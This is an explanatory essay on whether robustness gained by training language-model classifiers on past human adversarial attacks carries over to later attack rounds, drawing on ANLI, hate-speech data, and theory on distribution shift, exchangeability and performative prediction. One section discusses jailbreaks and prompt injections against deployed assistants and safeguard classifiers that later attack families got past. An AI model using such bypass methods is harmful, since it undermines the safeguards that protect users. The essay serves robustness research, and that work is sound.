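# Does robustness to past human attacks on language models carry over to future attacks?

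## Attack rounds and the claim that they share a generation process

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one of a few labels, such as "hateful" or "not hateful". Many classifiers start from a language model, a neural network that has learned statistical patterns from a large body of writing. Someone may try to get an abusive post past a moderation filter, and researchers pay people to try the same thing to find the filter's weak points first. An adversarial example is an input that someone has written or altered so that a model gets it wrong even though people agree on the right answer.

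The standard response is to collect such examples, add them to the training data and train the model again. Attackers then face a changed model and look for something else that works. Training on the old attacks may not prepare the model for the new ones. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) argue that past and future attacks come from the same process, so what a model learns from the first should help against the second. They tested this argument on two tasks.

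### Two tasks, and what a small edit can do

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected examples that the strongest models they could train misclassified. One premise explains that melee weapons are used for hand-to-hand combat, while ranged weapons act at a distance. A paid writer wrote the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." This contradicts the premise, but the model answered that it follows from the premise. The cause may be that most of the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. NLI models tend to answer "follows" when the two texts overlap heavily, a bias that Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*.

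Hate-speech detection means deciding whether a text abuses people because of a group characteristic such as religion, gender or ethnic origin. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had annotators write texts for this task, then change each one as little as possible to reverse its correct label. One of the harmless versions is "Muslims are not a threat to the UK", which becomes hateful if "not" is removed.

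Attacks on images rarely raise this problem, because an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. The classifier's answer may change, but a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so nobody needs to check the label again. Words can't be changed by such tiny amounts, and, as Sinha and colleagues point out, a small change to a text can overturn its meaning. Some edits, such as swapping two letters ("plcae" for "place"), preserve the meaning. Automatic attack methods typically rely on the assumption that their edits do too, but this is often false. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), participants put 28.14% of machine-altered texts in a different class from the original. Human attackers have the same problem when they can only change single words. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*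 (2021), they got a sentiment classifier to change its answer in about half of their attempts. Independent judges found the original sentiment intact in only 58% of those successes, so in many of the others the classifier's new answer may have been correct.

### How a round of attacks comes about

So someone other than the attacker has to confirm the correct answer. Model-in-the-loop collection, which includes this check, is any data collection in which writers try to make a model err and see its answer to each attempt. The model they write against is called the target model.

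1. **Train.** They trained a target model on existing NLI data. The first one was BERT-Large, a language model from 2018.
2. **Attack.** A writer received a premise and a required label, say "contradiction", and composed a hypothesis that deserved the label but that the model would misjudge. After each attempt the writer saw the probability that the model gave to every label, and could try again, up to five times per premise in the first round and ten times later. A verified success earned a bonus.
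3. **Verify.** Two other people checked each example that had fooled the model, and a third broke ties. Where the writer and the verifiers still disagreed, the researchers threw the example out. The melee hypothesis needed the tie-break: its verifiers answered "contradiction", "neither" and "contradiction".
4. **Retrain.** The researchers set some verified examples aside as a test set, added the rest of the round's material to the training data, and trained a new model.
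5. **Attack again.** Writers returned to step 2 with the new model as their target.

An attack round is one period of collecting attacks against one version of a model. ANLI has three rounds. Vidgen and colleagues ran four rounds on hate speech, and their twenty trained annotators produced roughly 10,000 entries in each. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the procedure into *Dynabench*, an open web platform for several tasks.

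Live feedback makes the attacks depend on the model. Vidgen's annotators said in discussion sessions that they adjusted their texts to the model's responses in every round. From the second round on, Nie and colleagues trained several copies of their model from different random starting points and picked one at random for each turn, so that writers would not home in on the quirks of a single copy. The copies still scored only 19.3% and 20.4% on the test sets of the second and third rounds, below the 33% expected from guessing, so the writers had found weaknesses that the copies shared. These results don't show whether a model with a different design or different training data would have had the same weaknesses.

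### Notation

Write $\theta_t$ for the target model in round $t$, $a_t$ for the attacks that people collect against it, and $X_t$ for the attack distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different attacks turn up in that round. (Sinha and colleagues write $X_{a_t}$ for the last.) Nobody observes $X_t$ directly; $a_t$ is a sample from it. The loop is then

$$\theta_0 \to a_0 \to \theta_1 \to a_1 \to \theta_2 \to \cdots$$

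Counting starts at zero, so the first round of ANLI supplies $a_0$.

Let $y(x)$ be the correct label of a text $x$ and $\hat{y}_{\theta}(x)$ the model's answer. Sinha and colleagues require $\hat{y}_{\theta_t}(x) \neq y(x)$ for every $x$ in $X_t$, so every attack succeeds against its own target and $\theta_t$ scores zero on its own round by construction. BERT-Large did score 0% on the first ANLI test set, but that score is no evidence of how good the model is. For the same reason, the accuracy of $\theta_1$ on $a_1$ cannot measure what training on $a_0$ achieved, since people selected $a_1$ for defeating $\theta_1$. Measuring carry-over, the improvement on later attacks caused by training on earlier ones, requires comparing two models on the same later attacks, only one of which was trained on the earlier attacks.

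The datasets don't fit the definition exactly. ANLI's training sets also contain attempts that the model got right, and about half the entries in the last three hate-speech rounds are small rewrites that annotators made without feedback from the model.

### Two ways for data to change

Distribution shift occurs when a model is used on data from a different distribution than the one it learned from. One of the two main forms here is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested only on cartoons. In symbols, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ does not. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language models on unfamiliar data, uses the same definition.

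Concept shift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, which means that the correct label for the same text changes. For instance, Vidgen and colleagues excluded abuse of men from their definition of hate. If they had reversed that rule between rounds, some texts would have needed a different label.

Under covariate shift, an old attack is still a correctly labelled example and at worst irrelevant, but under concept shift it can be misleading. In the mathematical analysis of regression in *Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024), prediction error rises with the amount of old training data when the shift is strong enough.

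Successive attack rounds look mostly like covariate shift, which is how Li and colleagues classify adversarial attacks. The texts change, but a contradiction in round one is still a contradiction in round three. However, labelling may not have been constant in Vidgen and colleagues' data, because they updated their annotation guidelines after each round. And when a program changes a text's meaning but keeps the old label, the error has the same effect on training as a concept shift would.

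A more important difference from the textbook case is that the new inputs in an attack round are exactly the ones that somebody found to work against the retrained model. $X_1$ therefore depends on $\theta_1$, which depends in turn on $a_0$, whereas the cartoons were drawn without regard to how well the classifier handled photographs.

### The claim

Attacks written by people are expensive. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of creating and validating an ANLI example at about a dollar, against 64 cents for a validated example in an earlier NLI dataset. Synthetic attacks, which a program or a model writes, cost much less, but most methods for producing them make small edits, while real attackers edit more heavily and learn from each other's successes. Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, therefore fitted a text generator to the human attacks in $a_0$ and trained a classifier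 on both the originals and the generator's imitations. They published the work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024.

Imitations of old attacks might help against new ones because, according to the paper, past and future attacks "share an attack generation process", although there are "no guarantees" that $a_1$ and $a_2$ will resemble $a_0$. The paper hypothesizes that a generator that models the distribution of past attacks may capture something about the process more broadly. If it does, a classifier trained on the generator's output, a sample from an approximation $\widehat{X}_0$, should become robust to $X_0$ and also "reasonably robust" to $X_1$ and $X_2$.

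The argument resembles the case for studying past exam papers. Next year's questions will be different, but the same examiner will set them from the same syllabus, so a student who works through enough old papers learns the examiner's habits as well as the old answers. The argument can therefore hold even if $X_1$ does not look like $X_0$ on the surface. Unlike an ordinary examiner, though, attackers observe how the model responds and choose only attacks that succeed against it, which weakens the comparison.

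Sinha and colleagues present the two parts of the hypothesis as claims to test, and they report gains on later rounds. They present the underlying premise, that the rounds share a generation process, as known. Elsewhere in the paper, they support it with a narrower statement, that the later attacks come from "the same crowd-sourcing methods". The premise is fairly safe if "process" means the instructions, the interface and the way of recruiting writers. But in the full sense, an attack generation process includes everything that produces a round's attacks, such as the people, their incentives and tools, the source texts and the target model's responses, so retraining the model already changes it.

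The authors acknowledge part of this difficulty. They note that in practice the next attacks would depend on what can fool the newly trained classifier, and they collected no such attacks. Their $a_1$ and $a_2$ are recorded attacks that other people had written against other models, some of them larger. Kiela and colleagues raise the same worry about collecting data by having people attack a model, since the data may depend too heavily on that model. They write that "Obviously, we can't" account for models that do not exist yet, but they think that using a varied set of good models in the loop gives a reasonable approximation, again without a guarantee.

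### The same loop around deployed systems

Companies now run versions of this loop on products to defend against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in an email or web page for an AI agent to encounter). In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards of the model Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. This is one turn of the loop, from $\theta_0$ through $a_0$ to $\theta_1$. The 99% figure measures resistance to $a_0$, not to the further jailbreaks that Anthropic expects people to find.

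In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI describes training a browser agent on attacks that another model discovers, and says it expects adversaries to keep adapting. By July 2026, OpenAI had used such attackers to train several successive production models, according to its *GPT‑Red* (2026). Robustness has to carry over further here than in ANLI, because a program writes the training attacks, while the attacks that matter come from people with their own methods.

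Robustness to earlier attacks has not always carried over to later ones. Anthropic trained its first Constitutional Classifiers, which filter the inputs and outputs of its Claude models, on synthetic data, and they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that further testing then found two broad families of attack that still got through.

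Other detectors show similar unevenness. *DoubtProbe* (2026) proposes a different type of jailbreak defence, partly out of concern that detectors trained on curated attacks lag behind new ones. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a jailbreak classifier scored about eight percentage points lower when tested on data from a source kept wholly out of its training. The differences between kinds of attack can be much larger. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a general-purpose language model instructed to spot prompt injections missed 8.1% of the attacks in a jailbreak set and 80.5% in a set of indirect hijacks. Three purpose-built classifiers also did worst on the hijacks. These are different kinds of attack, not successive rounds, so the numbers do not measure carry-over over time, but they give an idea of how much an attacker stands to gain by switching from one kind to another.

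## Stating what "shared" means before testing it

Two attack rounds can share a generation process in at least five senses, some of which are much more informative about the next round than others. They run roughly from weak to strong, though a stronger one doesn't always include the weaker ones.

1. Same procedure: every round uses the same instructions and interface, and recruits from the same pool of people.
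2. Fixed labels: the correct label of any given text never changes.
3. Common tactics: attackers use the same stock of tactics in every round, and only the proportions change.
4. Exchangeable rounds: each round's attack distribution is a random draw from one fixed population of attack distributions, and the order of the rounds carries no information.
5. Fixed response map: a fixed rule gives the attack distribution for each target model, so attacks change only because the model does.

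### Same procedure

Anyone can check this reading by comparing the instructions, payment terms and recruitment rules of two rounds, without looking at the attacks. A difference in any of them refutes it. Sinha and colleagues rely on this reading when they describe their experiments as testing robustness "given fixed attack generation instructions and UI".

Even this is only roughly true of ANLI. Besides allowing more tries after the first round, Nie and colleagues raised the pay as the rounds became harder. They also changed the source of the premises, using only Wikipedia in the first two rounds and adding news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to articles in the third.

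If the procedure stayed the same, it did not cause any difference between rounds. But the attacks could still differ, because attackers can follow the same procedure and prepare new attacks for each target.

### Fixed labels

This reading amounts to covariate shift, under which every old attack remains a correct training example.

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a single one, and guarantees that the set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The ordinary guarantee doesn't cover new data from a different distribution. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) restores the guarantee when inputs relate to labels the same way in both datasets and we know how common each input is in the new data relative to the old. The method weights each old example by that ratio, so a text that is three times as common in the new data counts three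 times as much.

Nobody knows this ratio for attacks people haven't written yet. Reweighting also can't account for a new attack that has no counterpart among the old ones, because there is no old attack to give more weight to.

A single text whose correct label changes refutes the strict form of the assumption, and ANLI contains some. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) discusses a premise about a 2004 horror film that is a remake of a 1978 film of the same name. The hypothesis, written in 2019, is "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old." It was correct then, so its label was "follows". In 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, so the same hypothesis contradicts the premise.

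Cases like this probably don't matter much for ANLI as a whole. One expert reviewed the development sets (examples that researchers hold back for tuning) of all three rounds and disagreed with the recorded label in 3.3%, 2.5% and 2.2% of examples. If labelling conventions had drifted between rounds, the expert would probably have disagreed more often in later rounds.

### Common tactics

Let $Q_k$ be the distribution of attacks that use tactic $k$, and $\pi_{t,k}$ the share of that tactic in round $t$. The reading is then

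$$X_t = \sum_k \pi_{t,k}\, Q_k ,$$

where only the shares $\pi_{t,k}$ depend on the round.

A model's accuracy on any round is a weighted average of its accuracies on the separate tactics, so it can't be lower than its accuracy on the tactic it handles worst. Suppose a model gets 70% of number tricks right, 60% of word games and 80% of negations. If attackers have no other tactics, the model is guaranteed to score at least 60% in every future round, whatever mix they choose. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) derives related guarantees for new data sources that lie close to mixtures of the sources seen in training.

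Williams and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether ANLI looks like this. Their expert tagged all 3,200 development examples with the kinds of reasoning that decide the correct label. One example can have several tags, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the example turns on | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, including dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
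| Basic inference, such as negation and comparison | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Working out who or what a word refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky language, such as wordplay and implied meaning | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Outside facts and plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

All five kinds appear in every round, in different proportions, as the reading predicts. Williams and colleagues suggest that number tricks became rarer because the first target model was weak at them and later models had learned from the first round's attacks. The figures only partly fit this explanation. The share of number tricks hardly fell against the second target, even though it had already trained on those attacks. The share halved in the third round, when the source texts also changed.

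One of the reading's two weak points is that the answer depends on how finely one divides the tactics. With five broad categories, it is hard for an attack to count as new. The full scheme has 40 types, and a fine enough scheme would put every attack in its own category. A fair test therefore defines the categories from earlier rounds, and the reading fails if a sizeable share of later attacks fits none of them. The finer tags in ANLI suit this test fairly well, because Williams and colleagues developed them by reading samples from the first round.

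The other weak point is that $Q_k$ may change even if the name of the tactic does not. Number tricks that still fool a model after it has trained on number tricks may be harder than the old ones, in which case the 70% in the example above no longer applies. One can check this by measuring the accuracy of a model that was never a target on number tricks from each round. A clear difference between rounds means that $Q_k$ has changed.

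### Exchangeable rounds

Random quantities are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint probabilities unchanged. Cards from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable, so the third card is as likely to be an ace as the first. If attack rounds were exchangeable, someone given undated attacks from two rounds could only guess which round came first.

The idea comes from domain generalization, the problem of learning from several related data sources and doing well on a source that supplied no labelled training data. In 2011, Blanchard, Lee and Scott studied it with blood samples in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*. Each sample contains many thousands of cells, and the task is to pick out the lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. The measurements vary from cell to cell within a patient, and their distribution varies from patient to patient.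 In the paper's two-stage model, a patient's distribution is drawn at random from $\mu$, a probability distribution over distributions, and the patient's cells are then drawn from that distribution.

For attacks, each round corresponds to a patient and each attack to a cell. The model allows the same input to have different correct labels in different rounds, so exchangeability doesn't imply fixed labels.

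#### Why rounds count and examples mostly don't

Suppose there are $N$ rounds with $n$ examples each. Blanchard and colleagues bound the gap between a predictor's average loss on these rounds and its expected loss on a new one. Leaving their constants unexpanded, the gap is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no larger than

$$A\left(\frac{\log N+\log (1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{\alpha/2}+\frac{B}{\sqrt{N}}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log (1/\delta)}{N}} .$$

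Here $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the loss and the type of predictor, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. More examples per round shrink the term containing $n$. The other two terms contain $N$ but not $n$, so they would stay the same size even with infinitely many examples per round.

A simpler calculation shows where this comes from. Suppose a fixed model's accuracy varies between rounds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and someone estimates its average accuracy from three rounds of 1,000 attacks each. If the model gets about half of them right, the limited number of attacks adds a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the limited number of rounds adds $10/\sqrt{3}$, or about 5.8 points. Using a million attacks per round would reduce the first error to 0.03 points but leave the second unchanged.

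So for predicting a new round, ANLI provides a sample of only three rounds, even though it has more than 160,000 training examples. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) gives one minimum for the number of sources and another for the number of examples in each. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* calls an estimate of the average risk over all possible sources "uninformative for a practical number of source domains".

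#### The chance that the next round is the worst yet

Exchangeability does give one exact result, which requires no knowledge of $\mu$. Take a fixed model that nobody trained on any of the rounds. Let $e_1, \dots, e_K$ be its error rates on the $K$ rounds so far, and $e_{K+1}$ its error rate on the next. If the rounds are exchangeable, so are these error rates, because the same model produced all of them. Ignoring ties, one of the $K+1$ numbers is the highest, and it is equally likely to be in any position. Therefore

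$$P\big(e_{K+1} > \max(e_1,\dots,e_K)\big) = \frac{1}{K+1}.$$

After 3 rounds, the chance that the next one is the worst yet is 1/4. After 20 rounds, it is 1/21, or about 5%. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) reviews the connection to rank tests, which use the same reasoning. The formula doesn't limit how much worse the next round may be.

It is essential that nobody trained the model on the rounds, because a model usually does better on attacks from its training data than on new ones. If it was trained on the earlier rounds, the next round is likely to be its worst even if the attackers have changed nothing. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in general terms. Standard conformal guarantees require both exchangeable data and a training method that treats all data points alike.

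Given enough rounds, a steady trend in a fixed model's error rate would refute exchangeability. Nie and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model (a stronger relative of BERT) that had trained only on older NLI data and was never a target. Its score fell from 47.6% in the first round to 25.4% in the second and 22.1% in the third. But three exchangeable rounds would fall in exactly that order one time in six, so the ranking can't settle the question. A fourth round with an even lower score would have reduced that chance to 1 in 24, or about 4%.

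#### What retraining does

The choice of target models explains those scores better than chance does. Writers attacked BERT in the first round and RoBERTa models in the later rounds, so the later attacks had to fool models closely related to the one being tested.

Retraining creates the same kind of dependence, even if the type of model never changes. The second round's attacks were selected for defeating $\theta_1$, which was trained on the first round's attacks, $a_0$. The first round's attacks weren't selected for defeating a model trained on the second's, so the order of the rounds matters and they can't be exchangeable.

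*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that separates the effect of retraining from the effect of time. Crowd workers wrote 550 NLI hypotheses per round for 20 rounds, always about the same ten paragraphs. One group faced a model that never changed, and another faced a model retrained after every round. The groups worked in parallel, and no worker could join both.

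The fooling rate (the share of valid attempts that the model gets wrong) stayed roughly constant against the unchanging model and fell against the retrained one. Wallace and colleagues attribute the fluctuations against the unchanging model to differences in skill between workers. A roughly constant rate is compatible with exchangeable rounds but doesn't prove them, since the mix of attacks could change while the rate stays the same. The fall against the retrained model doesn't prove that workers changed their approach, because a better model will resist more of the same attempts. But even if their approach stayed the same, the successful attacks would differ, and $X_t$ consists only of successes.

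Weaker versions of the assumption have the same problem. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) allows the training sources to depend on one another, but it still requires the test sources to be independent of the training sources, and retraining breaks that condition.

Statisticians can sometimes handle such feedback if they know its form. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) extends conformal prediction to the case where researchers train a model on known molecules, such as proteins, and use it to choose which new ones to make. Protein designers can write down the rule they use to get from their model's predictions to new designs, but nobody has such a rule for a crowd of people trying to fool a classifier.

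### Fixed response map

The last reading assumes that such a rule exists, even if nobody knows it. Write $D$ for the response map, so that

$$X_t = D(\theta_t).$$

Attackers may do something different in every round, but only because they face a different model.

This is the basic setup of performative prediction, the study of predictions that influence what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions as examples. The lecture slides *Performative prediction in a stateful world* credit the version with a fixed map to Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt in 2020, and mention scams that grow more sophisticated in response to filters. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) counts adversarial examples as a case of performative prediction because the deployed model determines which inputs are adversarial.

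On its own, the claim that $D$ exists rules out almost nothing, because any record of attacks on a series of different models fits some map. Refuting it requires exposing the same model to attackers twice and finding that the attacks differ by more than chance would explain. This could easily happen if attackers remember what worked on earlier models or learn tricks from each other. The group that faced an unchanging model in Wallace and colleagues' experiment comes close to this test, but a steady fooling rate is only a partial check.

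#### The sensitivity condition and convergence

To predict the attacks on a new model from those on an old one, one also needs to know that $D$ doesn't jump. The theory requires a number $\varepsilon$ such that, for any two models,

$$W_1\big(D(\theta), D(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\, \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert_2 .$$

On the right is the distance between the two models' parameters. On the left is the earth mover's distance between the two attack distributions. If one pictures a distribution as a heap of soil, this is the average distance that the soil must travel to turn one heap into the other. (For texts, one first has to represent each text as a list of numbers, so that there is a distance to measure.)

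Suppose that after each round the developers train the next model to have the lowest possible average loss on $D(\theta_t)$. The convergence result has three assumptions:

- The response map satisfies the sensitivity condition with constant $\varepsilon$.
- The loss is $\mu$-strongly convex in the parameters, which means that it is bowl-shaped and curves upwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction.
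- The loss is $\beta$-smooth in the data: moving a data point by one unit changes the gradient, the slope that training follows, by at most $\beta$.

Now take two models at a distance $d$ from each other. Their attack distributions are at most $\varepsilon d$ apart, so the gradients that they produce in training differ by at most $\beta \varepsilon d$. Because the loss is bowl-shaped, the two retrained models are then at most $\beta \varepsilon d / \mu$ apart. Applied to successive rounds, this gives

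$$\lVert \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t \rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\mu}\, \lVert \theta_t-\theta_{t-1} \rVert .$$

If $\varepsilon < \mu/\beta$, each retraining changes the model less than the one before, and the sequence converges to a single stable point, a model that is optimal for the attacks it provokes. If each change is half the size of the one before, the changes shrink about a thousandfold in ten rounds. Each round would then be almost identical to the last, which is close to the best case for carry-over.

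The condition is easier to meet if part of the data doesn't respond to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if this part makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data, the ratio drops to $(1-\alpha)\varepsilon\beta/\mu$. If half of the data is fixed, for example, the condition allows attackers to be twice as sensitive to the model. The ordinary NLI examples in ANLI's training mix are data of this kind.

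Language models don't meet the theorem's assumption of a bowl-shaped loss, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for them, though retraining might still settle down.

Even convergence wouldn't guarantee robustness. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable point is the worst possible model. In a version with simple numbers, the model is a single number $\theta$, deploying it moves the data to $z = 0.75\,\theta$, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 - z\theta$. Each retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75, so $\theta$ converges to 0. But once the data have moved, the deployed model's loss is $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which is highest at 0. Each retraining step therefore increases the loss after deployment, even though it minimizes the loss on the latest data.

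#### Attackers who look for errors

Human attackers may not be able to satisfy the sensitivity condition if the attack distribution contains only successes. At a stable point, the model would have to be optimal for attacks that it gets wrong every time. In a two-label task such as hate-speech detection, this means that it always gives the correct label a probability below one half. A model that always gave each label a probability of one half would have a lower loss, so there is no stable point, and at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail.

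The sensitivity condition is the most open to doubt. Suppose that number tricks fool a model 51% of the time and word games 49%, and that every attacker uses whatever works best. A tiny change to the model's parameters can reverse the order, and then all the attackers switch to word games. The two models are almost identical but their attack distributions are far apart, so no finite $\varepsilon$ satisfies the condition.

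Real people are less precise than this, which helps. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, study people who change their own features to get past a classifier, such as loan applicants facing a score threshold. If some people respond perfectly and the rest never respond, their model has no stable threshold, and retraining swings between two values. If people instead respond to a slightly wrong idea of the threshold, the overall response becomes smooth and stable thresholds exist. They cite a field experiment in Kenya to support the second assumption. Participants who could see an app's exact decision rule tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but with a lot of variation.

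But this kind of noise doesn't remove the effect of keeping only successful attacks. In ANLI's second round, about 8% of the examples writers produced were verified model errors. Suppose that retraining fixes half of those errors and introduces equally many new ones. The old and new models would have the same accuracy and agree on 92% of all attempts. Yet half of the successful attacks would be different, even if writers submitted exactly the same attempts. The rarer a model's errors are, the more a given change in its answers alters the attack distribution.

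Errors do differ this much between models that look alike. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on the same NLI data. On ordinary test examples, all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On examples that swap subject and object ("the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor"), they scored between 0.0% and 66.2%. The swap would therefore work every time against the weakest copy and about one time in three against the strongest. We can't get $\varepsilon$ from these scores, because they measure how the copies behave, not how far apart their parameters are. But they do rule out standard accuracy as a guide to whether two models will attract the same attacks.

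### What Sinha and colleagues establish, and what they need

The common crowd-sourcing methods that Sinha and colleagues point to establish only the first reading, same procedure, and for ANLI only approximately.

Their hypothesis that imitating $a_0$ makes a classifier more robust to $a_1$ and $a_2$ needs more than this. Labels must stay nearly fixed, which seems true of ANLI but is less certain for the hate-speech data, where the guidelines changed between rounds. The rounds must also have tactics in common. The later rounds' tactics must be frequent enough in $a_0$ for a generator to pick them up, and later examples of a tactic must resemble earlier ones closely enough for what the classifier learned to apply. A gain on $a_1$ would be evidence of this overlap, but the crowd-sourcing method does not imply it.

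Even if exchangeability held, it would be of little use, because a generator that learns from $a_0$ alone has a sample of only one round. The next round would have a one-in-two chance of being worse for a fixed, untrained model.

The hypothesis doesn't need a fixed response map either, as long as $a_1$ and $a_2$ are recorded attacks on other people's models. But once someone deploys the new classifier, attackers will respond to it, and the gains will last only if training on the imitations doesn't lead attackers to a very different set of attacks.

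## Why training on past attacks can miss the next ones

Attacks can differ almost completely from one round to the next, even if the same people keep writing the same attempts in the same proportions. This is because an attempt only counts as an attack if it fools the current model, and retraining changes which attempts fool it.

### An example with three kinds of error

A hypothetical target model gets every number trick, word game and double negation wrong and everything else right. Of the texts people write to try to fool it, 10% are number tricks, 5% are word games and 2% are double negations, so the model errs on 17% of attempts. The developers retrain it on the successful attacks. The new model handles number tricks and word games but still fails on double negations, and the writers keep writing the same mix of texts.

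| | Share of attempts | Share of round-one attacks | Share of round-two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tricks | 10% | 59% | 0% |
| Word games | 5% | 29% | 0% |
| Double negations | 2% | 12% | 100% |

The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.88, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares.

More generally, let $P$ be the distribution of attempts and $E_t$ the set of texts that model $\theta_t$ gets wrong. The attack distribution $X_t$ is then $P$ restricted to $E_t$, and the distance between the first two rounds is

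$$1-\frac{P(E_0\cap E_1)}{\max\big(P(E_0),\,P(E_1)\big)} .$$

In the example, the distance is $1 - 2/17$, or about 0.88. The rounds share only the errors that survive retraining, so better retraining makes the rounds less alike. If the new model had also learned half of the double negations, the distance would have been 0.94. If it had fixed every old error and introduced a few new ones, the distance would have been 1.

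These two rounds share a generation process in every sense set out earlier except exchangeability. The procedure and labels stay the same, the same three tactics appear in different proportions, and a fixed response map determines the attacks for each model. Someone could verify every condition but exchangeability and still know very little about what the next round will look like.

#### Old attacks as a guide to new ones

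The retrained model gets 88% of the round-one attacks right and none of the round-two attacks. Developers who set their priorities by counting round-one attacks would work on number tricks, which will never succeed again. A text generator like the one Sinha and colleagues fitted to past attacks would produce number tricks and word games about 88% of the time.

The other 12% might still be useful, because a classifier trained on enough imitated double negations could learn to handle them, even though the two rounds look almost nothing alike.

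#### Low scores on new attacks

The retrained model scores 0% on the attacks collected against it, even though its error rate has fallen from 17% to 2%. Suppose a second team retrains the original model differently and fixes only the double negations. Its model still errs on 15% of attempts, and it also scores 0% on the attacks collected against it. But the first team's round-two attacks are all double negations, so the second team's model would score 100% on them, 100 points higher than the first team's model, despite having a much higher error rate.

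This also limits how one can measure carry-over. The original and retrained models both score 0% on the round-two attacks. Comparing them on those attacks can't show a benefit from training, because the original model can't score lower than the retrained model's 0%. A fair comparison needs attacks that nobody selected against either model, or a count of failed attempts. Writers needed about six attempts per success against the original model and about 50 against the retrained one.

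Tests can target people in the same way, as Bowman points out in the talk slides *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*. A person would score 0% on a test made up entirely of questions they got wrong. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as a measure of performance, but still considers the method promising for collecting training data.

### Selection in real data

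RoBERTa's scores of 25% and 22% on the later rounds of ANLI could simply mean that those rounds are hard. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* by training many models on the same older NLI data. On the second and third rounds, most models scored at chance (33%), and only the largest versions of a newer model, DeBERTa, did better. RoBERTa-Large, the type of model that writers attacked in those rounds, scored markedly below chance.

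Difficulty alone would lower a model's accuracy only to chance. A model scores clearly below chance when someone has picked examples because it, or a closely related model, gets them wrong. So the later rounds are harder for almost all models, and RoBERTa loses additional accuracy on them. Phang and colleagues caution that they had only two target models to examine, too few for a firm conclusion about human-written attacks.

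Their larger experiment replaced the writers with an automatic filter, which removes examples from an ordinary test set if simple classifiers, using a chosen model's internal representation of the text, usually get them right. They ran the filter with 18 models on four datasets. On one NLI test set where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, no model scored above 45% after filtering with a strong model. Models also tended to fall several places in the ranking when the filter used the same pretrained model, and none rose. The evaluated models were trained separately from the ones in the filter, so filtering puts closely related models at a disadvantage, as well as the model used in the filter.

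### A theory of repeated rounds

A dynamic benchmark is a dataset that grows by taking in the failures of current models. The hope, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe it, is steady progress as models learn from their own mistakes. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out how much progress one can guarantee. Their loop has three steps:

1. **Train.** A learner receives a mix of data and returns a model whose error rate on that mix is at most $\varepsilon$ above the best possible. (This $\varepsilon$ is an error rate and has nothing to do with the sensitivity of a response map.)
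2. **Attack.** Annotators find all of the model's errors, in the proportions in which they occur under $P$. This is $X_t$.
3. **Mix.** The next training mix consists of equal parts of the starting data and each round of attacks so far.

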